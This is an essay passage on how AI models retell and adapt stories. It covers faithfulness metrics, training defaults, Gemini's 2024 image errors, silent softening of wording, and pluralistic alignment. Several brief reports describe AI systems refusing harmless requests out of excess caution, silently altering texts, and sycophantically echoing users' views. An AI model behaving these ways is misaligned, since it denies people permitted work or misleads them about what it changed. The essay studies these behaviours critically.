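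That account is an interpretation, and Song and colleagues say it "is not the only defensible reading". In their example, Harry moves from "Punitive Justice" in the first book to "Empathic Forgiveness" in the fifth, and the death of his godfather helps mark the change. But right after that death, Harry chases the killer and tries to torture her. A model that played him as vengeful at that point would lose marks for a reading with good support in the text. Song and colleagues also trained a model on these scores, which raised its average from 60.2 to 68.2 and brought it closer to their interpretation of Harry.

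### Turning stories into numbers

Another approach compares stories using an *embedding model* instead of lists of facts. The model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. To compare two lists, a program treats them as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. This takes little computing and gives a number for any two stories, but it is less clear what the number measures.

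Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *FICSIM*, tested this on 90 fan stories from AO3, each between 10,001 and 488,772 words long. They chose stories begun after the site restricted web crawlers in December 2022, so that the models were unlikely to have trained on them, and asked every writer for permission. AO3's support staff had told them they could ask by leaving comments, but the site later suspended their account for spam, and they decided not to collect any more stories.

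AO3 writers label their stories with tags such as "Found Family" or "Epistolary". Johnson and colleagues grouped these tags by the kind of similarity they indicate, including plot, theme and style. For each kind, they estimated how alike two stories were by averaging the similarity between every tag on one and every tag on the other. They then checked whether the embedding models ranked pairs of stories in the same order as these estimates. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

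| Kind of similarity | Best correlation by any model |
|---|---|
| Plot | 0.19 |
| Characters' states and traits | 0.12 |
| Relationships | 0.24 |
| Theme | 0.14 |
| Period | 0.40 |
| Style | 0.23 |
| Tone and type of story | 0.21 |
| Same fandom | 0.50 |
| Same author | 0.41 |

The models were best at identifying when two stories shared a fandom or a writer, which the page header already lists. Prompting a model to focus on plot or theme beat the general comparison only 55% of the time. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

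The measure is also imprecise. Suppose two stories have the same two tags, "letters" and "torture", and the similarity between those tags is 0.2. The stories score only 0.6 when compared, because the average includes the mismatched pairs. Some of the low correlations may therefore be due to the tag-based measure rather than the models.

Still, the reliance on surface features is a serious problem for anyone who wants to score adaptations this way. One of the two imagined versions of "The Little Mermaid" from earlier only deletes the passages about souls, and the other is about a migrant who gives up her language. The first would very probably score as the closer match because it keeps nearly all of Andersen's words, while the second shares his theme but almost none of his nouns.

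### Imitating a dead author

Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pastiche Novel Generation*, tried to produce new chapters in an author's style. They trained small add-ons to existing language models in four steps. The model first learned to predict the next word of the novel, then to describe a character from a name, then to predict the next turn of the plot from the previous ones, and finally to expand a plot summary into full prose. They used the first six *Harry Potter* books and the first 80 chapters of *Dream of the Red Chamber* for training, and held back the last book and the last 40 chapters for testing.

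They scored the results against the real text using ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and GPT-4o, which gave marks from 1 to 5 for three aspects of style and for plot, motives and emotion. On the Chinese novel, training raised one model's mark for language from 2.80 to 3.58 and for the main storyline from 2.04 to 3.19. When the model only had to predict the plot, the storyline mark was 2.14. On *Harry Potter* the language also improved, but the marks for motives stayed level and those for emotion fell slightly. The method therefore reproduced an author's style more reliably than it predicted how the author would continue the story.

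Scoring a continuation by its closeness to the real ending can penalize good work, since a different chapter could be just as good and share few of its words. The problem is worse with *Dream of the Red Chamber*, whose printed ending may itself be unfaithful. Cao Xueqin died before the novel reached print, and it circulated in manuscripts of 80 chapters. The last 40 appeared in 1791, and many scholars think somebody else wrote them. Readers have argued ever since over whether they fit the hints Cao left about his characters' fates. A model that followed those hints better than the printed ending does would score lower for it.

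### Adding the scores up

Suppose we could measure everything perfectly. Two hypothetical retellings of the same tale get these scores, where 1 is as close as possible to the source.

| Retelling | Plot | Tone | Theme | Total if plot counts most (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Total if theme counts most (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

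Each retelling's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. With the first set of weights, A's total is 0.54 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.68, and A wins. B wins with the second set, although the scores for both retellings are unchanged. If tone keeps its weight of 0.2, A wins only when plot's weight is more than about 0.51.

A single score therefore includes a judgment about what matters in a story, even if nobody meant to make one. Using equal weights, which favours B by 0.70 to 0.53, means treating tone as exactly as important as plot. Leaving something out is also a judgment, because it gives that thing a weight of zero.

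Some researchers have reached the same conclusion about their own measures. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) argues for judging a character on separate dimensions instead of giving one overall score, and Wan and Chen measure consistency separately from writing quality. Separate scores would at least let a reader who cares about theme ignore the plot score.

### What it means when judges agree

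Once people agree on which text they mean, anyone can check some parts of faithfulness, such as whether the prince married somebody else, whether the fox has nine tails, or whether Harry could have known a particular fact in his first year. Tone and style can't be checked against a list, but careful readers can compare two passages and often agree. Readers can only partly check whether a version keeps the *point* of a story, as the complaint about Disney and the mermaid's soul showed.

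When there is no answer to look up, researchers rely on judges, and some give them detailed instructions. Under the rubric in *EvolvingWorld* (2026), for instance, judges consider whether a character would still be recognisable with the name hidden, and an ordinary farmer shouldn't show a grasp of advanced magical theory. Researchers then report how often the judges agree, usually using *kappa*, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Two people choosing at random between two options agree half the time, so 82% agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.65. Johnson and colleagues got those figures when two people decided which of two stories was more like a third. Han and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for two PhD-level readers who compared versions of *Dream of the Red Chamber* and preferred the trained model's 73.1% of the time.

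Agreement like this shows that the judges understood the question in the same way and could apply it consistently. A measure that two careful people can't reproduce is not much use. However, Johnson and colleagues let their judges skip comparisons they weren't sure about, so the 82% covers only the 158 out of 220 that neither skipped. That is reasonable for testing software, but when people disagree about an adaptation, the skipped cases may be the ones they disagree about.

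Agreement between people and a judging model can also look stronger than it is. In Song and colleagues' study, human scores had a 0.96 correlation with the model's, but the people had the model's verdict in front of them as a starting point, and people tend to stay near the number they start from.

Even honest and independent agreement only describes the people on the panel. Twenty readers who grew up with Valmiki's *Ramayana* would nearly all say that Rama should kill Ravana. Twenty readers raised on the Jain telling, in which Rama's brother kills him, could be just as unanimous that the brother should do it. Agreement would be high within each panel but low if the two were combined, though no one would have become a worse judge. An average would also hide the split, since ten marks of 5 and ten marks of 1 average 3, a mark no one gave and the same result as if all twenty had found the version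 middling. A test meant for a divided audience should therefore report who the judges were and how each group marked.

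## What do models change in a story when nobody asks?

Scores can show that a retelling has drifted from its source, but not why. A parent who types "tell my daughter the story of the Little Mermaid" gives no instruction about the ending, the witch or the knife, so the model uses its defaults. If the mermaid then marries the prince, or the witch turns out to have been lonely, quite possibly nobody at the company that made the model chose that change.

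### Where defaults come from

Companies filter training text before a model learns from it. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) explain that filters meant to remove pornography and hate speech also remove legitimate web pages, such as some about same-sex marriage. One definition of "toxic" language includes flirting, threats and insults, and they remark that without those "a novel would be rather dull". A filter that relied on this definition could easily remove stories with villains like the sea witch along with hate speech.

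The people who later rate the model's answers add their own bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to favour whichever answer the model was already more likely to give before fine-tuning, even when both are equally correct. This gives a familiar ending a small advantage, which training can then greatly enlarge. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of raters disagree, a model produces the majority's choice far more often than the size of the majority would justify.

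Suppose a model starts out equally likely to write either of two endings, and a share *p* of raters prefers the first. The usual method's target odds for that ending are (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β), where β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier version. If 60% of raters want the mermaid to marry and 40% want Andersen's ending, the raters' odds are 1.5 to 1. With β at 0.1, a common value, the model's target odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so she would marry 98% of the time. With β at 1, she would marry 60% of the time, matching the raters. Real training doesn't reach this target exactly, but it can turn a modest preference among raters into an ending the model almost always writes.

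Raters may also reward changes to the source. In a small test with eight books, *StoryLens* reports that readers were more satisfied with rewrites tailored to an audience than with the original text, though the rewrites were modestly less faithful. A company that trained on satisfaction alone would therefore train its model to depart from the books. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also shows that training on examples can make a model's output more or less varied, depending on the model and the examples, so loss of variety isn't inevitable.

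Safety training probably affects villains most. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested models on characters at four moral levels, from paragons to villains, and found that portrayals became less faithful at each step down. The models had the most trouble with deceit and manipulation, often substituting crude aggression. If the same happens in retellings, models should distort Disney's Ursula, who relies on disguise and trickery, more than Andersen's witch, who is frightening but keeps her word.

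Hidden prompt rewriting adds another set of defaults to pictures. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined the rewritten prompts that DALL-E 3 used for people from various countries doing everyday things. The rewritten prompts averaged nearly four sentences and often specified a person's age, gender or ethnicity when the user hadn't. The word "traditional" appeared in 88% of those about cooking. In an example from *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), which studied other image systems, "a cab driver" became an experienced driver in a vintage taxi with sunlight on "his weathered face", though the user had mentioned neither a man nor an old taxi. An illustrator who asks for "a Danish fishing village" may likewise get villagers in old-fashioned clothes without knowing that a rewriter added them.

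### New stories from the same village

Most research on these habits has asked models for original stories. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, prompted small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write or tell a story, without giving further details, and collected 20,000 stories. Just over half featured a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias. At least one of 11 words, mostly names and professions, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The name "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of contemporary novels.

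The Allen Institute publishes its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of the pattern. Only about 4% of the stories in the later rounds of training contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the examples for the model to imitate, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the last stage. Many of the other stories were fan fiction or had adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but haven't tested, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sex, which would leave Elias as one of the few safe options.

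Rettberg and Wigers found that plots were similarly uniform. In January 2025 they had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. In most of those they read, someone living in or returning to a small town finds that the community has lost touch with its heritage, and organises an event that brings people together. The Norwegian stories add fjords and forest spirits, and 20 of the 50 are titled "The Whispering Pines". By contrast, Norway's best-known folktale hero, Askeladden, leaves home, tricks his opponents, wins a princess and never goes back. Soldiers appear in the Palestinian stories, but villagers tend to respond with murals, vigils and olive trees.

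Rettberg and Wigers suspect that both the filtering and the model's preference for typical text cause this blandness, but they can't separate the two. Some of it may also come from human writers. Rettberg and Wigers cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 films by Hallmark, an American maker of cosy television romances, in which 40% of the heroines return to their hometown. They studied only one model and one prompt, and closely read stories from only a few countries.

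*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a story models change for different nationalities. Five models wrote children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. The researchers trained a program to guess the intended nationality, then deleted the most distinctive words until it no longer could. They needed to remove only 9–17% of the vocabulary, and the remaining text repeated many of the same phrases from country to country. The models had mostly changed the names, food and places. For 19 countries, mostly in the Global South, the distinctive words were on average offensive.

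Changing only the surface of a story is a fault when someone wants an original Indian story, but it might suit an adaptation. Bhatt and colleagues accept that it can be right when the aim is to preserve the content. A parent who wants "The Little Mermaid" set in a Hindu fishing village may well want to keep every event. But Andersen's plot depends on a Christian idea of the soul, and villagers who believe in rebirth wouldn't understand the mermaid's problem in the same way. If a model changed only the names, her motive would make little sense.

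Several studies also found that AI stories are unusually pleasant. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, cites research in which the mood of AI stories was consistently positive and calm, and other research in which readers found human endings more surprising and preferred them. It also cites a study in which AI-written children's stories described the appearance of girl protagonists over 55% more. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that characters in a set of AI-written science-fiction stories got on better than characters in stories by people.

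AI suggestions can also affect what people write themselves. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people in India and the United States write three short essays and an email, 65 of them with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. With suggestions, the Indian and American texts were more alike, with an embedding similarity of 0.54 instead of 0.48, and the Indian writers moved towards the American style more than the Americans moved towards the Indian style. The first festival GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas, but this made little difference to which festival the Indians chose. About one in eight wrote about Christmas without the suggestions, and about one in seven with them.

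The details changed more than the topics did. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family. Another, who had AI suggestions, wrote about lights, sweets, gifts and "joyous celebrations". These are single examples from different people, but the AI-assisted version, like Disney's, keeps the celebration and leaves out the religion.

### When there is a source to depart from

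All of this concerns new writing, and a model given Andersen's text may behave better. Fewer studies have tested models on existing stories. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up", in which a man who is lost asks a policeman the way to the station. In Kafka's ending the policeman says "Give it up!" and turns away. GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations, and none resembled Kafka's ending. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery.

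A continuation can be good without matching Kafka's, but these policemen are so helpful that there is barely a story left. Anyone who read only one continuation couldn't know how typical it was. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger test with 100 human-written stories and television plot summaries. GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3, both now old models, kept repeating plot elements across the alternative versions they generated, and seldom came up with what the human writers had done.

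Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, looked for the stage of training at which continuations lose their variety. They cut off 3,353 published stories at various points, 3,023 of them from *The New Yorker*, and had four versions of the same Allen Institute model finish each one. They then measured how unevenly each ending moved between subjects, since people tend to dwell on one thing and then jump to another. On the *New Yorker* stories, endings from the version with only the first round of training were 8% less uneven than the human endings. The gap grew to 15% after the model had learned from example answers and to 22% after preference training. Conflict and surprise also became rarer.

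The flattening was strongest for *The New Yorker* and weaker for amateur fiction, which was already closer to the model's usual manner. Readers may therefore notice little change in a new chapter of a soap opera but would notice a lot in a continuation of Kafka. Li and colleagues can't say which training examples caused the change. Their comparison between the first two training stages is also less controlled than the later ones, because the model versions received their instructions in different formats. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which learning from examples preserved variety and preference training reduced it, so preference training, the later stage, may have caused most of the flattening.

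Models also change a narrator's voice. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared 300 personal narratives with 2,700 rewrites by three models. All three models shifted the texts in the same direction on all 13 measures of style. For example, the rewrites had more varied vocabulary and fewer contractions and first-person words. The prompts asked for revision, so some change was welcome. But if models treat a narrator like Huckleberry Finn the same way, he will lose much of what readers like about him.

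The most detailed recent comparison of retellings with their sources, *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026), used news articles. The researchers had small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic turn about 2,000 articles into summaries and into stories told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim or a neutral observer. They then used other models to find distortions that the narrator's viewpoint couldn't justify. Stories were about six times as likely as summaries to leave out who committed a harmful act, as when "the army burned the village" becomes "the village burned". Of the distortions that clearly increased or reduced the perpetrator's responsibility, 67.4% made the perpetrator look less guilty.

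Fact checks mostly missed distortions of responsibility. Of 1,445 stories, 562 contained nothing that contradicted the article, but at least one judge found such a distortion in 34% of those. Both judges found one in only 27 of the 562, so the real rate is uncertain. Overall, both judges found one in 6.4% of stories and 0.4% of summaries.

Nobody seems to have run the same test on fairy tales, but a model retelling "The Little Mermaid" could turn "the witch cut out her tongue" into "she gave up her voice". A checker with a list of events would probably still mark the bargain as present, even though the witch is no longer violent and the mermaid seems to have chosen the loss herself.

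A cheerful retelling can also come from too much fidelity to the original text, rather than a bias toward happy endings. In an example from *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), a girl called Kimmy enjoys a school trip to Paris. The test changes one fact, so that her plane crashes and kills everyone on board, and asks for a new ending. One version of the model copied the original ending word for word, so the passengers still go shopping and sightseeing, and "Kimmy was very excited." Training the model to write sad endings wouldn't necessarily stop this copying.

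### Gemini's Vikings

The best-known example of a default going wrong came in February 2024, when Google let its Gemini app generate pictures of people. Image models tend to reproduce the imbalances in their training pictures, so companies had been trying to correct for this. *A Friendly Face* (2023) describes how OpenAI had extended DALL-E 2 to vary the people it showed when a prompt such as "a portrait of a teacher" didn't describe them. Google tuned Gemini with a similar aim. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users who asked for historical scenes then got black Vikings and black Nazi soldiers. Many also complained that Gemini wouldn't draw white people at all.

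Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after the launch. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). The tuning that varied the people in Gemini's pictures didn't account for scenes where variety would plainly be wrong, and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. He said the company had intended neither. The post doesn't explain whether the system varied the people by rewriting prompts or in some other way.

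In late August 2024, Google began bringing the pictures back with a newer image model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users in English. Google still barred realistic pictures of identifiable people and any depiction of minors. Taken literally, the ban on minors would have excluded Andersen's mermaid, who is fifteen when she first sees the prince.

Google's original aim was reasonable. If a user asks only for a doctor, there is no source for the picture to be faithful to, and showing only white men would misrepresent doctors. But a picture of a German soldier in 1943 should match the historical record, and the same correction made it false. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested this with historical events and found that instructions to show diverse people made DALL-E 3's groups more varied but less accurate.

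Without the correction, the model falls back on its training data and on the rewriter's defaults, such as the weathered cab driver, so the picture still isn't neutral. Andersen gives his mermaid blue eyes and skin like a rose petal but says very little about the sailors on the prince's ship, so an illustrator could reasonably draw them in many ways. The way the model usually draws them is also a default. Nolan chose who would play Helen and could explain his choice, but nobody at Google chose a black Viking.

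### When softening is deliberate

People noticed Google's mistake because they knew what Nazi soldiers looked like, but changes in wording are easier to miss. For *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 sentences containing slang, slurs and other sensitive expressions and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each one three times, without telling it to tone anything down. The model refused outright in only 232 of 70,041 attempts. But when language experts rated a sample, only 15.6% of the sentences they considered taboo were still taboo after paraphrasing, and 37.9% of the derogatory ones were still derogatory. By contrast, 87.1% of polite sentences stayed polite.

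So for every visible refusal, the model probably made many changes that the user couldn't see. The sentences came from the web, not from novels, and Ferrara and colleagues didn't compare the model with human paraphrasers, who might also avoid repeating a slur. Asking for the original wording doesn't always help. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) reports that one Llama model refused to translate texts more often when it was told to keep the profanity.

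Silently softening a story is sometimes fine. A parent who reads Andersen's "The Little Mermaid" aloud may skip the line where the witch cuts out the mermaid's tongue, and hardly anyone would call that dishonest, even though the child doesn't know. The parent knows, and can put the line back when the child is older. When a model softens the story without telling the parent, she doesn't know either. She has more or less agreed to the cut if she asked for a version for a four-year-old, but not if she only asked for the story.

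An old text with slurs is a harder case. Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* uses a racist slur more than 200 times. A model that summarises the plot can leave the word out without misleading anyone. But a pupil who asks for a close paraphrase of a chapter, for an essay on racism in the novel, needs to know how the characters talk. If the model makes them politer without saying so, she may conclude that Twain's Missouri was kinder than he described, and she will have lost some of her evidence. The model could still avoid printing the word, as long as the paraphrase shows where a character used a slur.

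Publishers have faced the same problem. In February 2023 the *Daily Telegraph* compared new Puffin editions of Roald Dahl's children's books with older ones and found hundreds of changes. Augustus Gloop, the greedy boy in *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, was now "enormous" instead of "fat". The publisher noted in the books that it regularly reviewed the language, but it didn't list the changes. After a week of protests it announced that it would also keep the older text in print, as a "Classic Collection". Some e-book owners reportedly found that their copies had changed anyway.

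That older text was itself a revision. Dahl had rewritten the Oompa-Loompas, the workers in Willy Wonka's factory, in the early 1970s, after critics objected to his original portrayal of them as African pygmies. Few people seem to want that version back. An author's own revision has a better claim than a publisher's, but Dahl's also shows that softening a children's book doesn't have to ruin it. The 2023 quarrel was manageable because both texts existed, so anyone could buy the one they preferred and a newspaper could compare them. A chatbot's retelling may exist only on one phone, and the next one will be different, so a newspaper is unlikely to catch the changes.

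### Is it enough to tell people?

Arguably, companies may choose almost any default as long as they disclose it. This works well for the line about the tongue. Parents disagree about whether a child should hear it, so no default will suit them all, but a short note is much less trouble than a wrong guess and lets each parent ask for the other version.

Announcing changes works less well when nobody has noticed them. A model can hardly announce that its witch has become less responsible for what she did if the people checking can't agree on whether she has. Park and colleagues relabelled 50 of the cases that had divided their judging models. When the dispute was over whether the narrator's viewpoint justified a distortion, they agreed with each other slightly less than would be expected by chance. A company could print a general warning that retellings may differ from the original, but that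 would be about as informative as the notice in the Dahl books.

Disclosure also wouldn't have solved Gemini's problem. A caption explaining that the system varies people's ethnicity would have explained the Nazi soldiers without making them more accurate, and the pictures would have spread without the caption. A note doesn't change what most people read, either. If the mermaid marries in 98% of retellings, each with an honest note about Andersen's version underneath, many children will still grow up knowing only the wedding. Some parents will follow up on the note, but people often accept the default.

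Disclosure therefore seems to matter more than the choice of default when the change is deliberate and specific, and reasonable people disagree about it. For mistakes and for habits that add up over millions of stories, the default matters more. A company can still disclose something useful about those habits because, unlike a parent, it can run the same request many times. It could ask its model for "The Little Mermaid" a thousand times and publish how often the mermaid marries.

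## How should a model answer when readers disagree?

Publishing how often a model has the mermaid marry would show people its tendencies, but the model would still have to write something for the next parent who asks. A company could give it one simple rule, such as always following the user or always following the text. Four invented requests show the results of such rules.

- A screenwriter asks for the scene in the *Odyssey* where Helen first appears, at home in Sparta ten years after the war. She doesn't mention Helen's looks.
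- A reader pastes in the latest chapter of a novel that a living author is publishing in instalments, and asks for the next one. The author has asked her readers not to do this.
- A father asks for "The Little Mermaid" with a happy ending, for his five-year-old.
- A publisher's app retells its detective novels for people learning English, and the publisher has told the model never to change the culprit. One user has grown fond of the murderer, a gardener, and wants him to be innocent.

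### Five simple rules

There is a good case for each of five rules. The model can follow the user, who is usually the person who will read the result and knows what she wants. It can defer to the rights holder, who has often put years of work or a lot of money into the story and can be held to account for its decisions. It can follow the text, which anyone can check and which stays the same however much people complain. It can offer several versions, which treats the disagreement as real and leaves the choice to the reader. Or it can refuse, which protects people who aren't there to object.

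| Rule | Helen's entrance | The next chapter | The happy mermaid | The detective app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the user | No instruction about her looks | A chapter the author didn't want | A happy ending, as he asked | An innocent gardener, against the publisher's instruction |
| Follow the rights holder | Nobody owns the poem | No chapter | Nobody owns the tale | A guilty gardener |
| Follow the text | Plenty about what she does, little about her face | No text to follow yet | Sea foam and spirits | A guilty gardener, even if the publisher would allow a change |
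| Offer several versions | Three Helens for a scene that needs one | Three chapters the author didn't want | A menu at bedtime | Several endings, most of them forbidden |
| Refuse | No scene | No chapter, even if the author herself is asking | No story | No story, though the app could have offered one |

Following the text works better for Helen than the quarrel over Nolan's casting might suggest. In Homer, she comes down from her room with a golden distaff and a silver work basket on wheels, and she is the first to say aloud that the young visitor looks like Odysseus's son. A screenwriter could build a good entrance from that. But the rule of following the text gives the father an ending he asked to avoid.

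Deferring to the rights holder doesn't help with the two old stories, and it could do some harm. A model looking for an authority on the mermaid might defer to Disney, which owns Ariel but not Andersen's tale.

Refusing a request also takes a side, though it can look modest. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes OpenAI's 2025 view that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda." OpenAI was writing about controversial subjects, but the point applies to the father's request too. Refusing him would enforce the opinion that a child should hear Andersen's ending or none.

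### Showing a range and steering to one answer

Researchers have been working on a more general form of this problem. *Alignment* means making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, and *pluralistic alignment* means doing so for people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model could do this.

A model with *Overton pluralism* presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. A model with *steerable pluralism* can faithfully take up a particular perspective on request. A model with *distributional pluralism* gives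 each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

Suppose 60% of parents want the mermaid to marry and 40% want Andersen's ending. A model with Overton pluralism would describe both endings to the father, and a steerable one would write whichever he chose. A distributional one would write the wedding 60% of the time. That is fairer to the minority than writing it 98% of the time, but this father would get an ending at random. Distributional pluralism makes more sense for details that nobody has specified, such as Helen's hair, because different screenwriters would get different Helens and no single version would become the standard.

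Overton pluralism suits questions about a story better than it suits the story itself. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, a study of question answering, found that much of the variety models seemed to lose in training had moved into longer answers that each covered several views. An answer about gun control can do that easily, but a story would be strange if it tried to include every reasonable ending, such as the mermaid both marrying the prince and not marrying him, so steerability matters more for writing stories.

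Models have done only moderately well at either in published tests, though many of the tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. Each participant gave their views on three of 60 political and moral questions and rated how well eight models' answers represented those views. The researchers grouped people by which of one another's statements they agreed with, and counted a group's view as covered if its members rated an answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. Individual models covered 35% to 41% of the views, and the best answers from all eight together covered 69%.

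The test closest to this subject used Harry Potter fan fiction. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) had five fairly small downloadable models write stories of 200 to 250 words, then used an embedding model to compare them with AO3 excerpts of the same length. They counted an excerpt as matched if at least one model's story was close enough to it. The models' stories matched 47% of the excerpts on average, while an equally large sample of other human excerpts matched 89%. Excerpts with familiar characters, Hogwarts and plenty of dialogue were easier to match. The models more often missed excerpts that had characters from outside the series or were written in sentence fragments.

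Some of that gap may come from the set-up, since the models wrote complete stories and the people's texts were excerpts written for other fans. Johnson and colleagues also found that embeddings capture plot and theme poorly. Still, the result suggests that when a model offers several versions, they may be too similar to give readers a real choice. A father offered three different endings, for example, could easily find that all three are weddings. Pooling the five models' stories added less and less variety, so asking a second model may not help much either. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models also overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a debate contains.

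Steering does not always work well. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could answer in line with the norms of particular Reddit communities, using 30 pairs of communities with contrasting outlooks. The best models were right about 65% of the time, compared with 81% for human experts. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that some values, such as conformity, hardly moved when researchers tried to steer models towards or away from them. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that the later rounds of training that make models easier to use can also make them harder to steer through the prompt, which may partly explain these difficulties.

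The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a change in the output doesn't prove that the steering worked. If someone asks for a Jain *Ramayana* and the model adds remarks about non-violence but still has Rama kill Ravana, the story has changed a good deal but doesn't match Vimalasuri's version, in which Lakshmana kills Ravana.

A model can also follow a user too closely. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer views when they knew what the user believed. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a model could therefore look pluralistic across a population while telling each person what they already think. A screenwriter who mentions that she sees Helen as a helpless victim might get a scene that leaves out Helen's sharp eyes and never learn that Homer offers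 a better portrayal.

### A procedure

Each of the five rules is useful for some part of a request, so it helps to take the parts in order.

1. Settle what the request already fixes. If the father wants a happy ending, the ending is happy.
2. Identify the version the person means, from the request and the conversation.
3. Respect firm limits, which include the law, safety rules and the instructions of whoever built the product.
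4. Choose a default for whatever is still open, keeping to the source where it has something to offer.
5. State any departure that matters and that the person didn't ask for.
6. Make the choices easy to reverse.

The screenwriter's case is simple because she means Homer's poem, no limit applies, and the text supplies the distaff, the basket and the remark about the visitor. A screenplay can leave Helen's face to the casting director, so the model needn't describe it. A video product has to show a face, so the model could vary its choice from one user to the next and mention that Homer leaves her looks mostly unspecified.

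The father probably means Andersen's tale, because people who have the Disney film in mind seldom need to ask for a happy ending. By default, the model should then keep as much of Andersen as a happy ending allows. For example, the mermaid might win her soul immediately by sparing the prince, which keeps the theme and removes only her three-hundred-year wait. If the model also has the witch take her voice by magic instead of with a knife, it should tell him, because he asked only to change the ending.

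In the detective app, the publisher's instruction is a firm limit, like the developer's in the *King Lear* study app. The model should say that it can't change the culprit here, and it could offer a scene in which the gardener explains himself, which may be what a reader who likes him wants.

The serial is the hardest of the four cases because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a firm limit. Someone who counts the author's request as one will want the model to decline. But the law is unsettled, and the reader only wants the chapter for herself. On balance, the model should probably write it, mention once that the author has asked people not to do this, and make clear that the chapter isn't the author's work. If the reader says she plans to post it under the author's name, the model should refuse.

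The last step matters because people often revise stories. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) traces how users edited 275,635 story prompts in a large public collection of chatbot logs. It arranges related prompts into 24,291 trees, in which each prompt branches from the earlier one it most resembles. Users most often changed the plot, but they also replaced one character with another about 2,700 times, moved the story to a different fictional universe about 1,400 times, and changed a character's ethnicity, nationality or culture about 1,000 times. Some of these users resemble what Gupta and colleagues call "story cyclers", people who ask for many versions of similar stories, and they might welcome a menu.

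In 94% of cases, the edited prompt appeared in a different conversation from the original. Deshmukh and colleagues left out follow-up requests such as "make it about a cat", so the figure overstates how often people start a new conversation. Still, it suggests that a model shouldn't rely on the user scrolling back to find out what the model decided. A line after the story, such as "Andersen's ending, made happy; no knife; about ten minutes to read aloud", gives the father something he can copy, edit and send again.

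### Writing a version and vouching for it

A model can write a story in which the mermaid marries the prince if the user wants one, because an event in a new story can't be false. But the claim that she marries him in Andersen's tale is false, whatever a user, owner or developer says.

This distinction settles some disputes that the procedure alone would leave open. If the reader of the serial asks the model to write what might happen next, it can invent something, but if she asks what *does* happen next, it should say that the author hasn't published that yet. The publisher of the detective story may decide who the culprit is in its app, and may also cut a chapter that learners find difficult. But it has no similar right to have the model tell a student that the shortened novel is complete.

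The same goes for Musk's *Odyssey*. Even if Grok Imagine made every scene as he wanted it, a chatbot asked whether the result was historically accurate should answer from the evidence. When the evidence supports several answers, as it does for how the *Ramayana* goes, the model should describe the main tellings and who holds to them. But it should pick a single telling when someone asks for a bedtime story.

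### When to ask first

A model can avoid some wrong guesses by asking a question before it starts. Too many questions are a nuisance, though, and a father with a tired child may not want any. A rough rule is to ask if

*chance of a wrong reading × minutes lost if it is wrong > minutes the question costs*

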